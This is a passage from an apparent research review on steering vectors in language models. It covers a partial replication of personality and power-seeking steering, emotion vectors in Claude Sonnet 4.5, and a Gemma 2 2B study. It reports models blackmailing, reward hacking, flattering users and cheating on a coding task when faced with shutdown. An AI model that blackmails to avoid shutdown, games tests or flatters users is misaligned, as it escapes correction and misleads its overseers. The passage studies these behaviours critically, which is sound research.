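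The personality results only partly replicated. With the original vector at 0.3, agreeableness fell from 77 to 62 and power-seeking rose from 19 to 33, while the random vector barely changed either score. But Machiavellianism stayed at 34, although the original team had reported an increase.

The team then built another vector by contrasting the human-grader prompts with prompts that mentioned no grader. Steering away from the human grader with this vector did not make the model more harmful in the agent scenarios, which makes it more likely that the original effect comes from the automated grader than from the absence of a person. Another reader asked for a comparison with unrelated contrasts, such as "top shelf" and "bottom shelf", and the team agreed it was needed. Given the book-shelf result on GLM-5, this seems the most important missing control.

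### Emotion vectors and misaligned actions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who felt each emotion, averaged its activations on those stories, and subtracted the mean over all emotions. They also removed directions that varied in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion.

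To measure preferences, the researchers first had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, from formatting tables to helping someone commit fraud, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. They then steered only at the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons with a rival would now win about 77% or 15%, respectively. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely tracked each emotion's earlier correlation with the model's preferences (r = 0.85).

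This is good evidence that the vectors affect forced choices, and the untouched activities provide a comparison. It doesn't show that the model's goals changed. As with the cheese, the vector may have changed how the model represents an option, so that formatting tables looks more pleasant, without changing how the model chooses between options.

Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors change the model's rates of blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy. Whether a vector raises or lowers the rate depends on the behaviour. According to *The Geometry of Yes*, a blog post that builds on their work, the "desperate" vector is associated with blackmail and reward hacking, while "loving", "happy" and "calm" are associated with sycophancy. An average over all misaligned actions could hide both effects.

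The "desperate" vector also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. In a scenario where blackmail is a way out of a crisis, the vector may therefore make the crisis seem worse without making the model more willing to blackmail in general. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by testing the vector in a scenario where desperation would favour a harmless action, such as asking for help.

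*Emotion steering moves cheat*, a small follow-up on Gemma 2 2B, suggests that steering's effect can depend heavily on the scenario. The model had failed a coding task seven times and faced shutdown if it failed again. Steering towards "calm and confident" raised cheating from 26% to 44% when the model could cheat by changing a setting, but lowered it from 46% to 8% when it could copy the answer from a file. If only the first scenario had been tested, the vector would have appeared to increase cheating. This is weak evidence. LessWrong's filter rejected the post as written with a language model, each figure comes from only 50 replies, and two judges agreed on what counted as cheating with a kappa of just 0.44. The rise could be due to chance, though the fall is too large for that.
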